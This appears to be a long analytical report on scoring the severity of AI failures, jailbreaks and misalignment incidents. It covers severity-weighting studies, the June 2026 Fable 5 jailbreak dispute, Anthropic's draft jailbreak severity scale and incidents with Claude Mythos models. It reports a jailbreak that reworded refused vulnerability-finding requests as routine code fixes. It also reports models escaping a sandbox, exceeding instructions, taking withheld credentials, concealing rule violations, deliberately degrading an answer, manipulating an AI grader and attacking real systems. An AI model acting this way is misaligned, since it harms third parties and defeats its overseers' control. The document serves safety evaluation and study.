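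Evaluators can avoid choosing a weight by ranking outcomes, as the win ratio does, or by looking at the worst results separately. *SHARP* (2026) reports a model's average risk, how much the risk varies between prompts, and CVaR₉₅, the average over the worst 5% of results. If models A and B each answered 100 prompts with at most one error per prompt, A's worst five replies would average 1 and B's would average (4 + *w*)/5, so B would be worse for any weight above 1. However, the choice of 5% is also a value judgement. Averaging over the worst 20% would bring back the break-even weight of 16.

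For each model, Jin and colleagues report how often it complied with dangerous requests and, separately, how severe its answers were when it did, rather than combining the two into a single score. If refusals count as zero, a model that complies 40% of the time with answers scoring 10 has the same average as one that complies 5% of the time with answers scoring 80. But if only answers scoring above 50 would be of real use to an attacker, only the second model is dangerous.

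Among the 12 models in the FUSE results, those that resisted pressure best did not give milder answers when they gave in. Over 41 months of releases, resistance changed differently in each developer's family of models, while the severity of compliant answers stayed within an 8.6-point range. OpenAI's results show that training can make failures less severe, but the FUSE results suggest that evaluators shouldn't infer less severe failures from a low failure rate.

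### How likely the harm is

A severe harm that almost nobody could carry out may deserve less attention than a lesser one that anyone could. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, propose scoring a reply by

expected harm = severity × P(execution | reply),

where the second term is the chance that a user could carry out the harm after reading the reply. They estimate this chance from the cost of acting, which includes expertise, equipment, time and legal obstacles. An AI model labelled the cost and severity of each request on short numerical scales, and people checked a sample of the cost labels.

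Chen and colleagues found that models refuse requests that pose unlikely threats more often than requests that pose likely ones. One of OpenAI's openly available models complied with 34.4% of requests of middling severity (level 3 out of 5) when the harm took the fewest resources to carry out, 6.9% at the next resource level, and none at the highest. In two large collections of real conversations, most harmful requests were for things that take few resources to do. Requests in standard safety tests required more resources on average, so these tests may overstate how safe models are against the requests people usually make.

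An important gap in the formula is that it doesn't subtract the harm that would have happened anyway. A model's help often matters least for the harms that are easiest to carry out. A person who wants to stab someone needs no instructions, so a model that provides them adds very little harm, whereas a model that explains a difficult step in making a weapon could add a great deal.

The severity scale also affects the result. Multiplying a level from 1 to 5 by a probability treats the worst catastrophe as five times as bad as the mildest harm. A level 5 catastrophe with a 10% chance scores 0.5, while a level 1 harm with a 60% chance scores 0.6. If the scale measured deaths or financial losses instead, the catastrophe would score far higher than the mild harm.

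Chen and colleagues also looked for the cause inside a small model from Meta, using a simple classifier that predicts refusals from the model's internal activity. The refusal signal was much stronger for severe requests than for mild ones, but it was weakest at medium costs and fairly strong at low ones. It therefore only partly explains why the OpenAI model complied most with the lowest-cost requests.

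Mild failures can be a poor guide to severe ones, partly because models are sensitive to severity. At the lowest cost, the OpenAI model complied with 86.5% of requests at severity 0 and 34.4% at severity 3. *ManagerBench* (2025) similarly found that when work goals conflicted with avoiding harm, models avoided harm more often if people had rated it as severe, although many still did badly in those cases. An evaluator who assumed that a model handles severe requests as carelessly as mild ones would overestimate the risk.

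Likelihood also depends on the user. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) scores likelihood and severity on separate scales, both with and without information about the user. Advice to quit a job may be harmless for someone with savings and ruinous for someone in debt.

### From the request to the reply

A violation rate also doesn't show whether a model's reply was more or less severe than the prompt. Hu and colleagues measured this by labelling each prompt and each reply separately as safe, low, medium or high in severity. They sent the prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 with content filters switched off.

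The reply was less severe than the prompt in 61% of cases, equally severe in 36%, and more severe in 3.2%. About 364 of the 447 equally severe replies were harmless answers to harmless prompts. The models matched the severity of only about 83 of roughly 850 harmful prompts.

Of the 40 replies that were more severe than the prompt, 32 followed a harmless prompt. The model had usually added harmful detail that the user hadn't requested. Filters that check only prompts could miss such replies.

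| Harmful replies | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a harmful prompt | 66 | 36 | 7 |
| After a harmless prompt | 29 | 3 | 0 |

A company that reviewed only the replies to harmful prompts would miss 32 of the 141 harmful replies, or 23%. Under NOHARM's severity weights of 1, 8 and 24, it would miss 9% of the total harm and none of the seven most severe replies. The filter therefore looks poor by count but fairly good by severity, although seven replies are too few to be confident. Annotators wrote the prompts to cover every severity level, so the percentages don't show how often such replies occur in ordinary use.

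### Failures that a single score hides

Severe failures also differ in kind. For *HarmProfile*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected more than 80,000 harmful outputs from 23 models and compared their content. On harassment, DeepSeek's model wrote step-by-step instructions, while xAI's Grok produced explicit abuse. A pass/fail test would mark both as failures.

On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.87 for helping with jailbreaks and 0.35 for copyright violations. GLM-5.1 scored 0.91 for financial scams and 0.47 for dehumanising language. An average over categories would depend heavily on which categories the evaluator included, as a pooled violation rate does.

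More capable models produced a wider variety of harmful content (a correlation of 0.55). Their content also tended to be more harmful, but that correlation was weaker (0.35) and could be due to chance. The harmfulness scores are uncertain because they average two automated measures that correlated at only 0.41. Using just one measure could change a model's position considerably.

### When raters disagree

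People disagree about how severe a harm is. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. The raters disagreed most about prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the range, which is where a grader has to draw the line between moderate and severe.

Features of the prompts explained about 27% of the variation in ratings, compared with about 2% for the raters' own traits. Raters gave higher scores to immediate dangers, such as harm to children, than to psychological or social harm. People who had experienced more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, while raters who were male, liberal or more educated tended to give lower ones.

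AI graders can't easily reproduce these differences. After seeing 100 of one person's ratings, GPT-5 predicted that person's other ratings with an average error of about 20 points. When it learned from the group's average ratings instead, the error was about 26 points.

Li and colleagues chose many borderline prompts, so people would probably agree more on an ordinary sample. NOHARM's physicians, who used the same detailed definitions of harm, gave scores within two points of each other on 95.5% of the actions they considered clearly appropriate or inappropriate. But even one dissenting expert can change a result. If one of three physicians had rated model B's severe error as moderate, NOHARM's rule would have cut the error's weight from 24 to 8. B's score would have fallen from 28 to 12, and A would again have been the worse model.

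## The June 2026 Fable 5 jailbreak and the severity scale that followed

Disagreements between raters about the severity of a failure usually just change its score, but in June 2026 a disagreement of this kind took Anthropic's two newest models offline for more than two weeks.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. The two shared one underlying model, as did the 5.1 models that followed. Fable 5 was public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times in advance and the government had not objected.

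On Thursday evening, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by Amazon researchers who believed they had jailbroken Fable 5. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was in contact with officials including the Treasury Secretary, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026).

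Officials spent hours early on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter imposing export controls, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

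The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day with an additional safeguard, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

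### What the two sides disputed

Much of the public account of the method comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review Amazon's report. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) summarises her findings. The researchers gave Fable 5 code that contained security flaws. It refused to look for the flaws when they asked directly, but it did closely related work when they described the task as routine programming. The researchers then turned its output into test scripts by hand. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

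Moussouris denied that this was a bypass, because people who defend software need this kind of help. In its first statement, Anthropic called the finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, and its executives told officials that the finding did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. By June 30 the company was calling it a method of bypassing the safeguards, though a minor one. The later description seems right, since Anthropic had set the safeguards to block such requests and a change of wording got one through.

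The bypass may not have given attackers anything new. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that many, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the small and cheap Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter arguing similarly that Anthropic's most capable models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

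Anthropic is a party to the dispute. The letter's signers include Moussouris, whom Anthropic had chosen as reviewer, and people from Google, one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners. But outsiders can easily check the claim about weaker models.

The larger weakness is the code Amazon used. Willison (2026) quotes Moussouris as saying that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. If weaker models can find all of these flaws, the exercise can't show whether the same method would get Fable 5 to find flaws that only it can find. A better test would use flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. Anthropic's account of its own tests doesn't describe such a test.

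Most of the government's account comes from unnamed sources. Sources told Axios that Amazon had reached portions of the Mythos model that posed a national security threat. An official said other models did not pose this kind of threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the government would not have acted if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. Amazon did not defend its report in public, and a spokesperson said only that governments often ask for the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

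The main disagreement is over whether the bypass was "isolated". If it came from a weakness that also affected dangerous requests, it was a near miss, and the government had reason to worry even though the output was harmless. There is some reason to think the weakness was narrower. The rewording worked because repairing faulty code is an ordinary job that involves finding the fault, and there is no equally ordinary way to ask for ransomware. But the same job includes finding new and difficult flaws, so the method might have worked for that too. Neither side has published evidence that settles the question.

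### The safety margin

Fable 5 relies on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and stop the main model from answering when they detect a dangerous request. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a client's network to test it; finding flaws that other public models can't | Block, until Anthropic can identify legitimate users |
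| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging; fixing simple or already identified flaws | Allow, apart from some false alarms |

The blocking in the last two rows is mostly deliberate. Anthropic sets the classifiers to stop many requests that are probably harmless and calls this buffer the *safety margin*.

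The margin makes certain jailbreaks harmless, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100, requests with true scores above 70 are dangerous, and a jailbreak lowers a request's score by 15 points. If the classifier blocks everything above 70, the jailbreak lets through dangerous requests with true scores of up to 85. If it blocks everything above 50, the same jailbreak lets through only requests with true scores of up to 65, none of which are dangerous. The drawback is that, without a jailbreak, the classifier also blocks every harmless request between 50 and 70.

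Anthropic distinguishes three types of jailbreak by how far they get:

- A *minor jailbreak* gets a request through that the classifiers would normally block, but only from the safety margin or sometimes from the ambiguous area just beyond it.
- A *narrow harmful jailbreak* unblocks one specific harmful behaviour. Anthropic usually rates these as low to moderate in severity, because an attacker can do only one thing with them.
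- A *universal jailbreak* unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour with a single technique.

On June 30 the company said that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far was minor and that nobody had found a universal one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety organization FAR.AI, reported that Fable 5's safeguards held in independent testing in July, while the safeguards of two rival models each broke for under $300.

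The margin would mislead an evaluator who counted jailbreaks. Widening it makes the classifiers block more harmless requests, and getting any of these through counts as a jailbreak. The number of successful jailbreaks could therefore rise while the chance of a dangerous one fell. The margin protects only against techniques that disguise a request slightly, and only if the developer has correctly judged which requests are harmless. The government did not accept Anthropic's judgement of which ones were.

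### The cost of the fix

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The company reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

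The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* also reported. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, so nobody outside the company can judge whether the fix was worthwhile. Even a small increase could matter on a popular coding tool. For example, if the classifier wrongly flagged one more request in every 1,000, it would interrupt 10,000 more harmless requests in every 10 million.

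The security benefit is also hard to see. When the classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws. Moussouris thought that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. If she and Anthropic are right about the original finding, the fix made Fable 5 less useful to prevent something that was never dangerous. The fix may still have been well worth that loss of usefulness if the method could also have exposed flaws that only Fable 5 can find.

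### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic argued that the episode had gone badly partly because developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. In early July it published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

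To place a jailbreak on the scale, assessors first score it on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
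| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in using AI models. A technique might produce work that impresses a professional hacker but require very skilled prompting, or it might require little prompting skill but produce unimpressive work. A technique that mixes many wrong answers with right ones scores lower on capability gain, because the attacker still needs an expert to tell them apart.

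The assessors add up the four scores and convert the total into a level. They can raise the level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three reasons for raising it: one output is severe enough by itself, no fix will be available soon, or the jailbreak is much worse when combined with another. The first reason covers a gap in the scoring, since a technique that reveals one catastrophic flaw in widely used software gets zero for breadth.

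A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. In two of its examples, someone jailbreaks an imaginary model in December 2021 and gets it to discover the flaw when no other tool can. Those jailbreaks count as severe. In a third example, the jailbroken model does the same thing today, but every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

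The scale compares a model with existing tools, so unlike the expected-harm formula, it leaves out harm that would have happened anyway. California's law similarly excludes risks from information that is already public.

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score zero for capability gain and be rated CJS-0. An official who believed it exposed part of what made Mythos special would score it high on capability gain. The technique was also simple and in the news within days, so the other axes would push the level up. The scale would have focused the June argument on how much capability the technique added, a question testers could answer, but it would not have settled the argument.

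The comparison with existing tools also means that a company's jailbreaks can become less severe simply because a rival releases a capable model with weak safeguards. If ten companies' models all gave attackers the same help, each company could correctly say that its own jailbreak added nothing, even though attackers would be much better off than if all ten models had refused.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* takes nearly the opposite approach. 0DIN offers bounties for jailbreaks and scores them from 0 to 10, with higher scores for techniques that work on more companies' models. This makes sense for a scheme meant to find weaknesses across the industry. Anthropic's scale is better suited to deciding whether to withdraw one model, because withdrawing it achieves little if attackers can use another model instead.

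### What adding the scores assumes

The four axes measure very different things, and it isn't obvious that anyone should add them. Risk behaves more like a product. A technique that is twice as useful to attackers and reaches twice as many of them should do about four times the harm. Adding is still correct if the scores are logarithms. Writing *G*, *B*, *E* and *D* for the sizes of the four factors,

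log(*G* × *B* × *E* × *D*) = log *G* + log *B* + log *E* + log *D*.

This also explains why capability gain has a special rule. If the gain is zero, the product is zero regardless of the other factors, and a sum of ordinary scores can't reproduce that.

Adding the scores works only if one extra point multiplies the risk by the same amount on every axis. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4. Technique X is powerful and broad but secret and hard to use, while technique Y is weak and narrow but widely known and easy to use.

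| | Technique X | Technique Y |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 1 |
| Breadth | 4 | 1 |
| Ease of weaponization | 0 | 3 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 3 |
| Sum | 8 | 8 |
| Relative risk if every point triples it | 6,561 | 6,561 |
| Relative risk if a point of capability gain multiplies it by 10 and other points triple it | 810,000 | 21,870 |

In the last row, X is 37 times as dangerous as Y, but the scale would put both at the same level. Anthropic describes its levels as logarithmic only in spirit and has not published evidence that a point is worth the same on each axis. The choice of scoring rule can determine the ranking, as the choice of severity weights can.

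Discoverability can also change suddenly. A secret jailbreak scores zero on this axis while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and gets the maximum score once someone posts it online. A government that waited for the score to rise would be acting after attackers had the technique. For a technique like X, it would be safer to report the first two axes separately alongside the total, so that a low total doesn't hide how much damage a leak could do.

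### Lessons from scoring software flaws

Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for nearly two decades to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. But Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research finding that organizations that use CVSS severity alone to decide which flaws to fix do no better than if they chose at random.

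CVSS measures how bad a flaw could be in theory, but not whether attackers use it or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. In clinical trial terms, it was a surrogate endpoint that people adopted without checking it against the outcome. The later Exploit Prediction Scoring System uses data on real attacks to estimate the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Organizations can use it to get the same protection with about an eighth of the work. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since replaced its CVSS-based deadlines with a decision process that considers more context.

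The CJS scale avoids part of this problem because two of its axes concern how quickly a jailbreak could lead to an attack. But assessors score those axes by judgement, and there is no record of attacks comparable to the one used for the exploit predictions. Until someone collects such data, nobody can check whether a CJS-3 jailbreak leads to more harm than a CJS-2.

Resilient Cyber also objects that the scale leaves out exposure. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's servers by itself than in a customer service chatbot. The developer can't score exposure in advance, because it depends on what each customer connects the model to. Organizations had to make similar adjustments to CVSS scores themselves, and most didn't make them.

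### Who does the grading

The rule against lowering a level applies only after the developer has scored the four axes. A developer that wants to play down a failure could therefore still do so by giving zero for capability gain, which would end the scoring.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that developers have a reason to do this, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. They add that companies grade jailbreaks by unpublished rules, so a finding that one company rates most serious might barely interest another. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI (now SpaceXAI), with evidence that the model had given guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

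Both support the CJS scale and want other companies to help extend it beyond cybersecurity. They propose an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them and tell every affected developer. Until it exists, they want researchers to be able to appeal to an outside expert, and developers that overrule the expert to publish how often they do so. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and might gain from such a system. But the conflict of interest they describe is real, because in June Anthropic stood to lose its main product if others judged the jailbreak severe.

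Governments are not neutral either. Kahn reports that an official told reporters the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", a label that has no bearing on whether the assessment was correct. An independent body would need enough technical skill to check the capability gain and enough standing for both sides to accept its answer.

Resilient Cyber would give the job to an existing standards organization such as OWASP, a software security non-profit that is developing its own score for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author is a founding member of that project. The industry has moved towards doing the work itself. In September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a new safety standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

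In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes all three companies, proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as a system similar to CVSS that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble those in Anthropic's draft, so the main ideas seem to have spread to other developers within about four months.

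No government appears to have adopted either scale as a rule for when to restrict a model. In June, a US official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration before release. That test depends on the model's capability, so a developer could not pass it by showing that every known jailbreak was minor.

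## Claude Mythos Preview: fewer failures, more serious ones

A jailbreak needs someone who wants the model to misbehave, but a model can also do harm during an ordinary task for an honest user, for instance by deleting files it had no permission to touch. Researchers call a model *aligned* if it behaves as its developers intend. They test for misalignment much as they test for harmful answers, by counting how often it happens.

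In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of its Mythos models. It gave the model only to selected partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the system card, Anthropic called the model the best-aligned it had released, by a significant margin, on essentially every dimension it could measure, but also wrote that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

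Anthropic explained this with a comparison to mountain guides. An experienced guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire experienced guides for harder climbs and follow them to more dangerous places, so the clients may be in more danger with the experienced guide.

### What improved

In adversarial tests, Mythos Preview cooperated with misuse less than half as often as Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model, with no increase in needless refusals. Behaviours related to deception also fell by more than half. On coding problems that no model could solve honestly, Mythos Preview cheated less often than any earlier Anthropic model. On a wider set of more than 100 coding tasks, it scored higher than Opus 4.6 on all six qualities Anthropic measured, including honesty and the avoidance of destructive actions. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that, in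 a test of destructive behaviour, the final version attempted a destructive action in 0.3% of cases.

A few results were worse. When outside testers started conversations with invented turns in which the model was already sabotaging its safeguards, Mythos Preview was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage. Another outside tester, Andon Labs, told early versions of Mythos Preview to pursue a single goal in a competitive setting, and they acted more aggressively than Opus 4.6.

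Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity during its main behavioural tests and found evidence in about 29% of the transcripts that the model had privately considered whether it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its scores will overstate how well it behaves in real use. Anthropic thought the rate was low enough for its tests to give a reasonably complete picture.

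### The rare incidents

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, and the company recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. During one test, a simulated user told the model to try to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model succeeded, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. The model then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked.

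On another occasion, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation that was no longer useful. It stopped all similar evaluations, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. Early versions also obtained login credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, and one published a user's internal technical material against the user's wishes.

In a few cases, the model broke a rule and then hid the violation. One early version came across the exact answer to a question by a forbidden method, and reasoned that the answer it submitted should not be too accurate. The table gives the rates Anthropic reported for this and other behaviour. A completion is a single output from the model.

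| Behaviour | How often | In the final version? |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round restrictions to finish a task | Under 0.01% of completions | Yes, but less |
| Concealing a broken rule | Under 0.001% of interactions | No clear case |
| Other clear dishonesty, such as planting a software flaw and then reporting it as a discovery | Under 0.0002% of completions | No clear case |
| Putting confidential material on web pages that outsiders could open | Under 0.0002% of completions | Yes |
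| Trying to manipulate an AI system that was judging its work | Fewer than 10 instances | None found |

If a model breaks a rule and hides it once in 100,000 interactions, a test of 5,000 interactions has only about a 5% chance of including at least one case.

All of the most severe incidents came from earlier versions. Anthropic changed the training several times to address these behaviours, and some of the most effective changes came after those versions. The company has not seen the final version misbehave as severely or try to deceive anyone in the same way, though the model still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake. The absence of clear cover-ups is encouraging but hard to interpret, because Anthropic's monitoring had found them in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. By the rule of three, it would take about three million transcripts without one to show that the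 final version's rate was below one in a million, and that version had been in use for less than six weeks when the system card came out.

The early versions were already less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6. Anyone choosing by failure rate would have picked the early versions, which later caused the incidents.

### What the early tests missed

Anthropic had expected a very capable model and took a new precaution. It tested Mythos Preview's alignment for 24 hours before letting staff use it as an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools). A team ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel, found no sign of coherent harmful goals, and recommended going ahead.

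The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. After reviewing what had gone wrong, Anthropic concluded that it had not tested the model hard enough in long working sessions, the setting that concerned it most. Its automated tester, an AI system that invents scenarios, cannot easily simulate a very long session on a networked computer. The worst behaviours were also so rare that finding them would have taken far more transcripts. Limiting the trial to a small group made it safer but exposed the model to less variety than use across the company would have, and the 24-hour limit led the team to concentrate on the most blatant failures.

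An earlier, milder warning sign was that the model sometimes cheated on its tasks during training. Anthropic was concerned but did not know how this would affect its behaviour in real use, although experiments have shown that minor cheating can lead to more serious misbehaviour.

### Exposure, failure rate and harm

The best average score and the greatest risk are compatible because the average score measures only one of the things that determine risk. The harm to expect from a model over some period is

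expected harm = exposure × failure rate × harm per failure.

Exposure here means only the number of tasks, because powers and supervision are hard to express as one number and also affect the other two terms. In a hypothetical example, a newer model fails a quarter as often as an older one but does ten times as much harm when it fails.

| | Older model | Newer model, same use | Newer model, three times the use |
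|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 million | 1 million | 3 million |
| Failures per 10,000 tasks | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Total failures | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| Harm per failure | 1 unit | 10 units | 10 units |
| Expected harm | 400 units | 1,000 units | 3,000 units |

Expected harm rises to 2.5 times its original level if use stays the same, and to 7.5 times if use triples. An evaluator who compared only failure rates would report a 75% improvement in both cases. To keep expected harm at 400 units, the newer model's failure rate would have to be a tenth of the older model's if use stayed the same, and a thirtieth if use tripled.

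Harm per failure rises with capability because a more skilled model can do more damage when it acts badly. A model that can barely write a program, for example, is unlikely to get into a system its user has closed off. A more skilled model may also choose methods that its users don't understand, so they take longer to notice a problem.

People trust a reliable model with longer jobs, wider permissions and less supervision, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The falling failure rate is one reason for that trust, so a better score can itself add to the risk. Similarly, some asthma patients may have felt better on salmeterol and stopped taking their steroids.

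Trusting a model more can raise its failure rate in real use. Mythos Preview tried to get around restrictions most often when it lacked the access a task required or when a fault stopped it from finishing. A model trusted with longer and harder jobs will meet more of these obstacles, and a failure rate measured on short tests won't account for them.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) separates the chance that a model attempts a harmful action from the chance that the attempt succeeds. Mythos Preview tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, or one attempt in five. If a later model tried half as often but succeeded four times in five, a test that counted attempts would show an improvement even though the number of successes had doubled.

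Nobody has measured the harm per failure for Mythos Preview, and the tenfold increase in the example is illustrative. Average harm per failure depends heavily on the worst failures, including some that have never happened. Anthropic's statement that the model posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any of its models is therefore a judgement, though the company had little commercial reason to make it.

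### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic publishes a rating of the risk that a misaligned model inside a powerful organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later disaster more likely. For example, the model could alter the results of safety research. The rating is in words, with no probability attached. In February 2026, Anthropic called the risk "very low but not negligible". In April, with Mythos Preview in use, it called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

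In August Anthropic raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". The new rating also covered more capable models, including an unreleased one called Model 2, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) described as heavily used by Anthropic's staff.

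The incidents happened during hacking tests built by an outside company, in which a model had to break into a fictional target. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30 and a fourth in September.

In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library that programmers around the world use. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was similar to the imaginary target's, downloaded its users' data and deleted records.

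Anthropic first said the models seemed to have believed they were in a simulation, but withdrew that explanation after a longer investigation. Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, but it had disregarded strong evidence that they were real. When researchers reran parts of the session with clearer evidence, it acknowledged that it might do real harm and usually continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

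Anthropic had seen both underlying problems before: a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue, and a willingness to do harm to finish a task. It wrote that the incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences of these failures could be. In the formula, this corresponds to a higher estimate of the harm per failure.

Routine audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and an overall failure rate would not have revealed it either. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only the four incidents, which involved seven model runs, or about one transcript in 69 million. Most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar, but even among the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged for possible internet access, the rate was about one in 1.3 million.

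The rate was very different when Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models always wrote first that the environment was simulated, which was true this time.

Mythos 5 also did unusually badly on tests of the specific behaviours behind the incidents. A count of milder failures might therefore have given a warning, if Anthropic had chosen failures with the same causes. Anthropic has since added such tests to its pre-release checks.

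### METR's explanation for the low risk

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the August rating in October. Its best guess was also that the risk was low, but its main reason differed from the company's. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and gave less credit to the safeguards or alignment training.

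Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also relies on limited capabilities, since one of its main claims is that the models are unlikely to be good at secretly evading oversight. It adds that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment the company knows about. However, after seeing some examples withheld from the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

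The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Developers are quickly making models more capable. If METR is right, each advance weakens the main reason to think the risk is low, even if the failure rate keeps falling. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examined the risk that AI models will greatly speed up AI research itself. The reviewers, who had much more access this time, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

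### The case that this is progress

The same evidence can also be read more favourably, as a sign that alignment training is working. Mythos Preview failed less often than Opus 4.6, and the severe incidents in April's system card came from versions that Anthropic had already replaced. When the company found a problem, it changed the training, and the clearest cases of deception disappeared. The later fall from 80% to 30% in the simulated incident also supports this reading. Under the formula, that fall reduces expected harm unless exposure and harm per failure together grow more than about 2.7-fold.

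Anthropic had improved its monitoring since releasing Opus 4.6, so some of the apparent increase in serious incidents may also come from catching behaviour in Mythos Preview that it would have missed in earlier models.

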